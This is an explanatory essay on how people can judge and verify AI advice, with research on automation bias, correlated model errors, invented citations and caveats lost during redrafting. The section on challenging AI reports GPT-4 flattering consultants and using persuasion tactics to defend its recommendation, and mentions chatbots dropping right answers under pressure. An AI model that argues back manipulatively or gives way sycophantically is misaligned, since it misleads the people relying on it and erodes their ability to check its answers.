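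He starts with the cost of a mistake. If the email doesn't count and he learns this in May, he will owe at least another $1,000. If he learns it this week, he can still send a letter. Let w be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error, and L the loss he then avoids. A check can also mislead him, so let f be the chance that it turns him against a right answer, and M what that would cost. The check is worth making if

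w·d·L − (1 − w)·f·M > cost of the check

If the chatbot gets such questions right 80% of the time, and he would catch half of its errors by reading the lease for an hour, that hour is worth about 0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $100. False alarms hardly matter here, because they would only lead him to write a needless letter. They matter much more when rejecting good advice does as much harm as taking bad advice, as with the earlier user who got fewer answers right by scrutinizing a 90% accurate AI.

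Next he splits the answer into claims and asks how he could check each one. He should include the answer's unstated assumptions, because people reading an AI's plan tend to overlook what it leaves out, as Colombatto's participants did.

| Claim | Way to check it | What the tenant finds |
|---|---|---|
| The lease requires one full calendar month's notice | Look it up in the lease | It does |
| Notice on 3 March ends the tenancy on 30 April | Calculate with a calendar | April is the first full month after 3 March, so this follows |
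| The landlord has the email (taken for granted) | Try something safe: ask him to confirm the leaving date in writing | No reply so far |
| An email counts as notice | Look it up in the lease, or ask an expert | The clause reads "in writing, delivered to the landlord's address" |
| No law overrides the lease (taken for granted) | Ask an expert or an official advice service | Not yet known |

A user should check the answer against a source that the chatbot did not write, such as the lease itself or the official text of a law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 current AI models without internet access on 1,042 questions. Only about half of the legal rules that the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or did not exist. Access to documents does not eliminate errors. The paper cites earlier research in which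 commercial legal tools that retrieve documents still answered wrongly 17% to 33% of the time.

A safe trial takes little money or effort, is easy to undo, and is likely to turn out differently if the claim is wrong. Writing to the landlord meets these conditions, and a written yes would probably settle the matter. The man who ate sodium bromide was also running a trial, but it was unsafe because he was already in hospital by the time he got a result.

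The tenant should first check the claim his decision depends on, which is often not the easiest one to check. Suppose an answer is right only if five independent claims are all true. Four are each 98% likely to be true and the fifth is 70% likely, so the answer is about 65% likely to be right. Confirming one of the safe claims raises that to 66%, while confirming the doubtful one raises it to 92%. Someone who starts with the easy claims can spend an evening confirming them and learn almost nothing about whether the answer is right.

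For the tenant, the doubtful claim is that an email counts. He has found the clause but cannot tell whether an inbox is an "address", and reading more about calendar months will not help. He should stop checking at this point and consult someone who would know.

Before paying anyone, he can ask whether there is a way to make the claim irrelevant. It is still March, so he can deliver a letter to the landlord's address and keep proof of delivery. April will still be a full month's notice, and it no longer matters whether the email counted. (He still needs to ask an advice service about the last claim in the table.)

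If it were already April, the tenant would no longer have that option. In the earlier example, a lawyer was not worth her $200 fee, because she would be right 95% of the time and the chatbot 80%. Now that he has found the weak point, the tenant might put the chatbot's chance of being right at only 60%. The lawyer would then save him 0.35 × $1,000, or $350, which is more than her fee, and he can ask her about one clause rather than the whole dispute.

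### Research that confirms a wrong answer

The tenant's checks are narrow because novices who only read generally about a subject may become more confident in the AI's answer, whether or not it is right.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first estimated how likely each was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and revised their estimates again.

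GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were right on 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 had also given them a list of points to investigate. They could have done as well by accepting every answer immediately, which would have saved them about 16 hours of research each. Participants moved towards GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong. They moved less when it was wrong, but the difference was too small for them to do better than if they had simply accepted its answers.

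Their written explanations suggest why. Several reasoned that the AI was probably correct because they had found nothing to contradict it. That follows only if their research would probably have found a contradiction if there was one. For questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that just 39% of the points on its lists were likely to lead a novice towards the right answer.

The other weakness is that a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a reader is 75% sure of an answer and confirms a background detail that would be true in 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. She should now be 78% sure. If she instead confirms a claim that would be true in 95% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones, she should be 93% sure. The two discoveries may feel equally reassuring. A novice can therefore also use the earlier exercise, naming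 what would show an answer to be wrong, to decide where to search. The tenant would look for a clause about how to deliver notices rather than a general article about ending a lease.

The experiment was a hard test. It used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and the researchers had reworded many questions so that pasting them into a search engine would not turn up the answer. A tenant who has the lease has better evidence than most of these participants could find.

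People also choose poorly which answers to check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and little on the answer itself. Considering first how serious a mistake would be at least bases the decision to check on something other than temperament.

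### Judging the adviser instead

A novice who can neither check the crucial claim nor avoid relying on it has to judge its source. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. He was writing about human experts, and only some of this evidence is as useful for judging an AI.

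A novice usually can't assess an expert's arguments directly, because the arguments depend on facts only experts know. But Goldman thought a novice might notice when one expert answers every objection and the other keeps failing to. He granted that this may only show who is the better debater. The evidence is weaker still with a chatbot, which can produce a fluent rebuttal for either side on request.

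One experiment has tested something close to this. In preliminary work, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people discuss difficult questions with an AI model, and showed half of them arguments for both possible answers beforehand. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who had seen the arguments 73%, and the others 69%. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that the arguments improved accuracy where the model was wrong. The arguments still gave people no advantage over the model alone, so the tenant shouldn't try to judge such a debate.

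Test results can partly serve as a model's credentials. In the Colombian study, the best model answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but on questions that required a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Both tests ranked the models in almost the same order, so an exam score is a good guide to which model is better at legal questions, but not to how far to trust its written answers. If anything, the models whose written answers addressed the question most directly were less often correct.

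An adviser's interests matter for both humans and AI, and the earlier questions about fees and advertising apply here too.

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, because a novice can sometimes verify a result without understanding how the expert reached it. Someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted. The tenant could keep a note of the legal answers he later confirmed. But a short record proves little. If a chatbot has been right ten times out of ten, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and thirty out of thirty only lowers that limit to just under 10%. The record also has to come from similar questions, and the developer may replace the model before the record is long enough to be useful.

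Goldman's point about agreement applies especially to AI. If experts would repeat another expert's opinion whether or not it was true, hearing it from them as well adds no evidence, no matter how many of them there are.

### When two AI models agree

If the tenant asks a second AI model the same question and it gives the same answer, how much he learns depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

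Let e be how often each model is wrong, j how often both are wrong on the same question, and s the share of those joint errors in which they give the same wrong answer. Both are right with probability 1 − 2e + j, so

chance that a shared answer is wrong = j·s / (j·s + 1 − 2e + j)

Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. If they give the same wrong answer in half of the cases where both are wrong, they agree on a wrong answer for 0.5% of questions. So when they agree, the chance that their answer is wrong is only about 0.6%.

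Now suppose that the second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors and makes the rest of its own errors on questions that the first gets right. The two models give the same wrong answer on 6% of questions and the right answer on 86%, so when they agree, the tenant's risk of error falls from 10% to 6.5%. Most people would expect two matching answers to reduce the risk much more.

AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate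 models, even those from different companies.

This 60% is s in the formula, not the 60% in the example, which is the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats. If errors were otherwise independent, raising s from 50% to 60% would increase the chance that a shared answer is wrong only from 0.6% to 0.7%. How often both models fail on the same question, j, matters more.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) analyzed 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions. All 37 failed on 160 of them. If the models' errors were independent, and each model missed as many as 70% of the questions, all 37 would miss the same question only about twice in a million questions. Questions that are hard for one model are evidently hard for the rest.

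However, near-total agreement among the models was sometimes a good sign, even when it contradicted the official answer. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. For six of those questions, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

The problem may be growing, because Kim and colleagues take the greater overlap in errors among more accurate models as a sign that newer models may be converging, even when they differ on the surface. Asking a second chatbot to check the first one's answer has the same problem. When the researchers used one model to grade another, the grader overrated weaker models because it accepted the errors it shared with them.

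In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who consulted another AI were right more often, while those who used web search were not. But participants chose their own sources, so the difference may reflect the kind of people who chose each one. The researchers had also planted the chatbot's wrong answers, so a second AI was not especially likely to repeat them. A second AI will be less help when the chatbot makes its own mistakes.

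The tenant learns more when two models disagree than when they agree. In both versions of the example, the chance that the first model is right falls from 90% to about 50% if the second gives a different answer. He should then find the claim on which the two answers differ, because his decision probably depends on it. He should not pick whichever answer he prefers or use a third chatbot to break the tie.

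### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and many add links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether either helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave 308 people two-choice questions, each of which fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI model that was correct half the time. The answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

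| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Their accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Calculated accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

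Kim and colleagues chose questions on which the wrong answer seems more plausible, so people shown only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Adding explanations led people to accept more answers of both kinds. Adding sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

The last column shows what accuracy would be if the AI were right 90% of the time and people still accepted answers at the same rates. Explanations would then improve accuracy more than sources, because most of the answers people reject would be right. Even with the best display, people would score far below the 90% they would get by accepting every answer. So an aid that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones slightly better does not always produce the most right answers.

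Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked on a source were right only 37% of the time, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. People who had sources but did not click were right 24% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so clicking may not explain all of that gap. A novice can use a link to check a claim only if he opens it with a particular claim in mind.

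Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, 70% of people accepted the answer, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. This looks promising for novices, since dividing one number by another takes no special knowledge. But only three questions had such contradictions, and the AI's answer was wrong each time, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would also reject a right answer because its explanation contradicted itself.

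It might help to put the evidence on the same page as the answer, so nobody has to follow a link. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people, who decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a disputed claim or do more research. Participants named the evidence as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong, though they used it less when they also had a written explanation. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the study cannot show whether it helped people tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones. In early trials, some people read the evidence so closely that they ignored the AI, and the researchers changed the task to draw their attention back to the AI. Ignoring the AI and reading the evidence would have been reasonable for someone who wanted to know whether the claim was true.

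### Warnings, delays and an AI that declines to answer

Most chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a notice with two other aids in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They gave their own answer, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and answered again. Some saw a reminder to verify the advice, some saw highlighting on the words the model was least certain about, and some saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

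| Logic questions | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated mostly made people more reluctant to follow the advice. They rejected more of the wrong advice but seemed to reject more of the right advice too, and neither aid reliably improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed. The plain reminder improved that ratio on the logic questions but not on the jars, and with a dozen comparisons in all, one result at p = .04 could well be luck. The researchers had also deliberately chosen questions that anyone could work out by thinking harder, but the tenant won't learn what his landlord's "address" means from a reminder to verify.

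*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) includes a review which found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids considered. For example, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnoses. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, improving people's ability to catch its errors in three different tasks. This makes sense, because such a description applies to some answers and not others. If the tenant were told that the model often gets local notice rules wrong, they would know which clause to check.

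Around 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested ways to slow people down, which they called cognitive forcing functions, such as a timer that prevents quick answers. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, about 200 people took part, and when the simulated AI gave wrong suggestions, those who faced these obstacles did better than those who received explanations. They also disliked the obstacles, and the benefit went mainly to people who already enjoyed thinking hard. They may have done better on wrong suggestions only because they were more suspicious of the AI, so the result does not establish that delay helped them tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

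The experiment with the logic questions and jars is a partial update. Everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a forcing function, yet people who saw ordinary advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice on the logic questions. Leaving the answer out of the advice slowed people down further. On the jars, it nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first estimate, but it didn't make them follow the advice more selectively. Extra time helps someone who knows enough to judge the advice, but the tenant would do better to spend it phoning an advice service.

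An AI that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong could help a novice separate right answers from wrong ones. In an invented example, an AI would get 90 of 100 questions right, but it declines to answer 6 of the 10 it would get wrong and 9 of the 90 it would get right. Of the 85 answers it gives, 81 are right, so a person who accepts them all is right about 95% of the time instead of 90%, and knows which 15 questions to take elsewhere. The benefit depends on how well the AI can recognise its own errors.

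Whether withholding advice helps also depends on whether people still listen when the AI does answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the selective AI's advice, while the others tended to accept less. All the advice was sound, so any fall in acceptance was a loss, and the experiment could not show whether people became better at rejecting bad advice. The AI also withheld advice at random. Novices would have better reason to trust the advice they got if the AI withheld advice when it was likely to be wrong, but they would have to know that it did so.

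## Spotting bad AI advice in your own profession

If the tenant pays a lawyer to interpret one clause, the lawyer may ask an AI about it herself. She can read a lease and knows how courts treat emailed notices, so she should catch mistakes the tenant would miss. Experiments with professionals, most of them doctors, only partly support this. Expertise usually helps people reject wrong advice, but even experienced specialists follow some of it, and they also reject a good deal of correct advice.

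### Trials with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had just completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, conventional references or both. Half the doctors got GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

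Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning at 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered results by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. Only about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop was probably larger among those who did. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

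*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the results of an older experiment that shows more clearly what experience contributes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

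| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column, so the gap overstates how much the wrong ones lowered scores. Still, the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

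Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 to consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. It improved their work on tasks within its abilities, but on a business case chosen to be beyond its abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. In medicine, *Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

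### How far experience protects

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, with the guideline and textbook passages it cited, and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 errors but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

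Doctors switched 64% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and held firm 65% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong. This gives a discrimination (d′) of about 0.7 on the measure from the first section, compared with 0.4 in Berger's datasets. The doctors could somewhat tell right advice from wrong, and CORA clearly helped them. But the published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the specialists would have scored about five points higher by accepting every answer.

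That comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, and it only lets the doctors keep an answer or change it. At work, a doctor who doubts the AI can open a guideline or order a test before deciding. A needless doubt then takes some time to resolve, whereas in the experiment it led to a wrong answer. Professionals therefore do better to check advice they doubt than to overrule it immediately.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors rejected an AI's advice more often than residents did, but their rejections were no more accurate than those of senior residents. Clinicians diagnosed ear images themselves before seeing the AI's diagnosis. When the two differed, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis 66% of the time and residents 80% to 84%. After rejecting it, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents in 14 of 30, and junior residents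 in 8 of 48, a figure calculated from the totals. Some of these errors may have been hard to avoid, because the AI could have been wrong too.

Professionals may also reject advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, describes experiments in which auditors discounted good advice based on AI because it made them feel their own AI skills were inadequate.

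Expertise looks more protective in a large study by Xu and colleagues (2026), which tested nearly 800 people, from the general public to primary care doctors, with an AI that diagnosed skin conditions. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the AI's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for wrong advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than doctors did, which suggests that practice protects people better than study alone. But doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

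### When the AI argues back

A professional who suspects an error may challenge the AI. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied such challenges. BCG consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined how the model replied to the 72 consultants who tried to validate its output. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) puts the total number of consultants at 244, so it seems that fewer than a third tried.

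GPT-4 defended its original recommendation more strongly as a consultant continued to challenge it. It first responded to questions with more supporting statistics. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, its replies came to resemble a sales pitch, mixing claims of credibility, logical argument and appeals to partnership.

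This looks like the opposite of what happened in earlier experiments, where chatbots dropped correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" The tasks were very different, and the consultants worked on an open-ended case where almost any recommendation has something in its favour. Walsh gives no figure for how often the consultants gave in, so the study is better evidence of the model's behaviour than of its effect. If a model may abandon a right answer and defend a wrong one, its response to a challenge tells a reviewer little about whether the answer is right. Kellogg and her colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat.

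### Why experts miss errors

An error can be hard to spot when the work around it is correct, especially if the error is small. A lawyer who reads nine accurate paragraphs has some reason to trust the tenth. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. They revised their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21%) as after a correct output (17%), so noticing a problem did not reliably affect whether they revised.

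Professionals may also miss bad advice on topics just outside their expertise. An employment lawyer asked about a dismissal may accept an AI's paragraph on how the settlement is taxed because she is qualified to judge the rest of the document, even though she is a novice in tax. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify.

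Polish makes this worse. A tidy memo from a junior colleague usually means that somebody spent time on it and noticed the difficult points but, as with the tenant's letter, polish in an AI's answer doesn't show that. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

Time pressure may also matter, though the evidence is thin. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seems to have made the resulting errors more severe.

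Reviewers also have reason to expect that they will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose each passage gives a reviewer some feeling of suspicion. For sound passages it averages 0, for faulty ones it averages d′, and in both cases it varies with a standard deviation of 1. Let π be the share of passages that are faulty. If missing a fault and raising a false alarm are equally costly, she does best to object only when her suspicion exceeds

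d′/2 + ln[(1 − π)/π] / d′

With a d′ of 2, far better than that of the doctors in Chanda's study, she should miss 16% of faults when half the passages are faulty, 54% when one in ten is, and 83% when one in fifty is. She is as skilled and careful as before, but faults are now so rare that most of her suspicions are false alarms, and she does better to ignore all but the strongest.

She can correct for this by giving missed faults more weight in the same formula. If missing a fault is C times as bad as a false alarm, (1 − π)/π becomes (1 − π)/(πC). With one passage in fifty faulty and C at 49, she is back to missing 16% of the faults, but she also queries 16% of the sound passages. A reviewer who rarely queries sound passages is probably missing errors.

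Psychologists have found that people searching images, such as X-rays of luggage for weapons, overlook rare targets more often than common ones. The trials above do not test whether this holds for AI advice, because each used a single error rate. Those rates were high, at half the cases in Qazi's trial and 12 in 40 in Dratsch's, so professionals may catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work.

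Rare errors may do little harm in total. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Wrong predictions misled pathologists in 12 observations, a tenth of the AI's errors.

### What reveals each kind of error

No single way of reading catches every error, because errors show up in different ways. It helps to sort them by what a reviewer would have to look at to find them.

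| Error | What reveals it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A search for the source | A court judgment that is in no legal database |
| Real source that does not support the claim | The passage itself | A case cited for a rule that it does not contain |
| Outdated or foreign rule | The current official text | An old threshold for registering for a tax |
| Dropped caveat | An earlier version | "If the sale completes after 1 June" has vanished |
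| Omission | A list made before reading | A letter ending a lease that ignores the deadline |
| Wrong premise from the client | The original documents | A claim for a bonus that the contract never promised |

Invented sources get the most attention, partly because they have embarrassed lawyers in court. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents. About a quarter of the citations in the GPT-3.5 models' drafts were to cases that did not exist or had a different name from the one cited. The share fell to 1.2% for a GPT-4o model from 2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, so a lawyer is less likely to recognise a false one from memory.

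Anyone with access to the right database can check that a cited case exists, but it takes a lawyer to tell whether the case supports the argument. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had seen commercial legal tools cite real cases that did not support their claims. For example, a tool might cite a real case for the claim that a court would recognise temporary insanity under certain conditions, when the case contains no such statement.

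Chanda's study shows how persuasive a real source can be. Doctors read each passage that CORA had cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and judged whether it supported the answer. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors gave up their own answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a passage supported CORA, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so doctors who already doubted themselves may have been more likely to see support. Chanda and colleagues think the doctors had trouble telling a passage about the right disease and drug from one that proved the answer.

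An outdated rule can pass a check like this, because the source exists and matches the AI's answer. Accountancy Age's *AI isn’t replacing accountants… it’s creating more work* (2026) describes a sole trader who asked a chatbot when to register for VAT, a sales tax, and concluded that they had six months to spare. The trader received a backdated bill and a penalty. The article suggests the chatbot may have relied on old or American material, but this is a guess.

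A wrong premise is harder to find in the draft than any of these, because every later step may follow correctly from it. Professionals can introduce one themselves. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports this in medicine, and an earlier section described models building legal analyses on a client's mistaken account.

### How a condition disappears

Several people often redraft professional advice in different formats before anyone acts on it. A commentary on Mondaq, which carries articles by law and accountancy firms, argues that this redrafting is a greater long-term risk than invented sources, because each redraft can leave out an assumption even when the AI does exactly what the user asked.

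An owner will make $2 million by selling her company. Under an invented tax rule, she pays 10% if she has held the shares for two years and investments make up less than 20% of the company's assets. Otherwise she pays 25%. She will have held the shares for two years on 1 June. Her adviser writes a technical note and then uses an AI to redraft it four times.

| Version | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
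| Technical note | "The 10% rate should apply if the sale completes on or after 1 June and investments stay below 20% of assets. The client puts them at 12%. We have not seen the accounts." | – |
| Internal summary | "The 10% rate should apply if the sale completes on or after 1 June and investments (12%) stay below 20%." | The warning that nobody has checked the 12% |
| Client letter | "With investments of only 12%, you should qualify for the 10% rate on a sale from 1 June." | The 20% limit |
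| Letter revised to sound clearer | "You qualify for the 10% rate. We suggest completing in June." | The date as a condition, and the word "should" |
| Board paper | "Tax on the sale: $200,000." | Everything that could change the figure |

The buyer then asks to complete in May. The board sees no reason to refuse, and the tax comes to $500,000. Each version was a fair summary of the one before, so a reviewer who compared only neighbouring drafts might have approved them all. If each redraft keeps any given condition 90% of the time, a condition has a 66% chance of surviving four redrafts, and three conditions have only a 28% chance of all surviving. (Human editors drop caveats too, but an AI makes it so easy to produce another version that there may be more of them.)

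The nearest experimental evidence comes from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, a Microsoft study (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) that tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and computer code. The researchers gave each model pairs of instructions that cancel out, such as splitting a ledger into files by type of expense and then merging the files again. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference was the model's error.

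The three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had damaged between 6% and 11% of the content after four edits, and an average of 25% after 20. About 80% of the total loss came from a few pairs of edits that each lost 10% or more of the document, often right after a pair that the models had completed almost perfectly. A reviewer who finds one redraft clean therefore can't assume that the next will be.

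Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones altered it, which is harder to notice because nothing looks missing. The models did well with Python code and worse with ordinary prose, and they did more damage to longer documents.

The models Laban tested worked without human review, and their scores measured how well whole documents survived, so they don't measure how often an AI drops a caveat from tax advice. A summary also has to leave something out, whereas these edits should have preserved everything. The experiment does support the idea that errors build up over repeated edits. The problem seems to be shrinking, since GPT-5.4 scored 71.5% after 20 edits, compared with 14.7% for the much older GPT-4o.

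### Reviewing an AI draft

AB magazine, from the accountancy body ACCA, argues that traditional reviews fail to catch AI mistakes. In the method below, reviewers use their own knowledge before the draft can influence them. Researchers have tested the first step and parts of the fourth. The rest is professional custom, supported by reasoning and some indirect evidence.

Before opening the draft, the reviewer should write down her own provisional answer, even if only in two lines. In Xu's study, doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first. Seeing it first may not always lead to worse results, though. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Writing an answer first can also entrench a mistake. According to *What's the Difference?* (2026),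 pathologists who had made a wrong estimate became more attached to it when an AI gave the same wrong figure, so a draft that matches the reviewer's first answer still needs checking.

Next, she should check the facts in the accounts, the contract or the test results. If she starts with the draft, she will be working from facts the AI selected. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (2026), the neuroscience writer Tim Requarth describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices of houses. Those prices influenced estate agents as much as students, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it. Requarth adds that someone can reject every suggestion an AI makes and still adopt its view of which questions matter. For the company sale, the adviser would check the share register and the balance sheet, and note that the answer depends on the date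 and the 20% limit.

The third step is to look for what the draft leaves out, and that note is also the best tool for doing so. Colombatto's participants overlooked steps missing from an AI's plan, but they were lay people, and none of the trials above tested whether a list made in advance helps professionals.

The fourth step is to open the sources, beginning with those the conclusion depends on. Opening them is not enough, since the doctors in Chanda's study opened the passages and still went wrong. The reviewer should find the sentence that proves the claim, copy it beside the claim, and check that it is current and applies to this client. If she finds only sentences on the same subject, the claim has no support yet. Chanda and colleagues suggest that AI systems label which passages prove a claim and which are only on the same subject, but they have not tested this.

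Software can do part of the checking. In Liu's tests, GPT-5 with access to legal searches caught 84% of planted citation errors, but only 53% of wrong page references. Its other published score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It can help a reviewer decide where to look, but the reviewer still has to check what it flags.

If the advice has been through several versions, the fifth step is to compare the latest version with the original as well as with the previous one. A program that highlights changes will find every altered word but, as the Mondaq commentary points out, it may not show which change matters. The adviser can list the three conditions from her note on a separate sheet and check the board paper for each one.

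Finally, she can test the conclusion by changing a fact that should change the answer, such as moving the sale to 15 May, and following the draft's reasoning again. If the answer is still 10%, the reasoning does not properly account for the date. She can also change a fact that should not matter, such as the buyer's name, and check that the answer stays the same. The test takes a few minutes and needs no outside source, but it suits a professional better than a novice because it depends on knowing which facts should matter.

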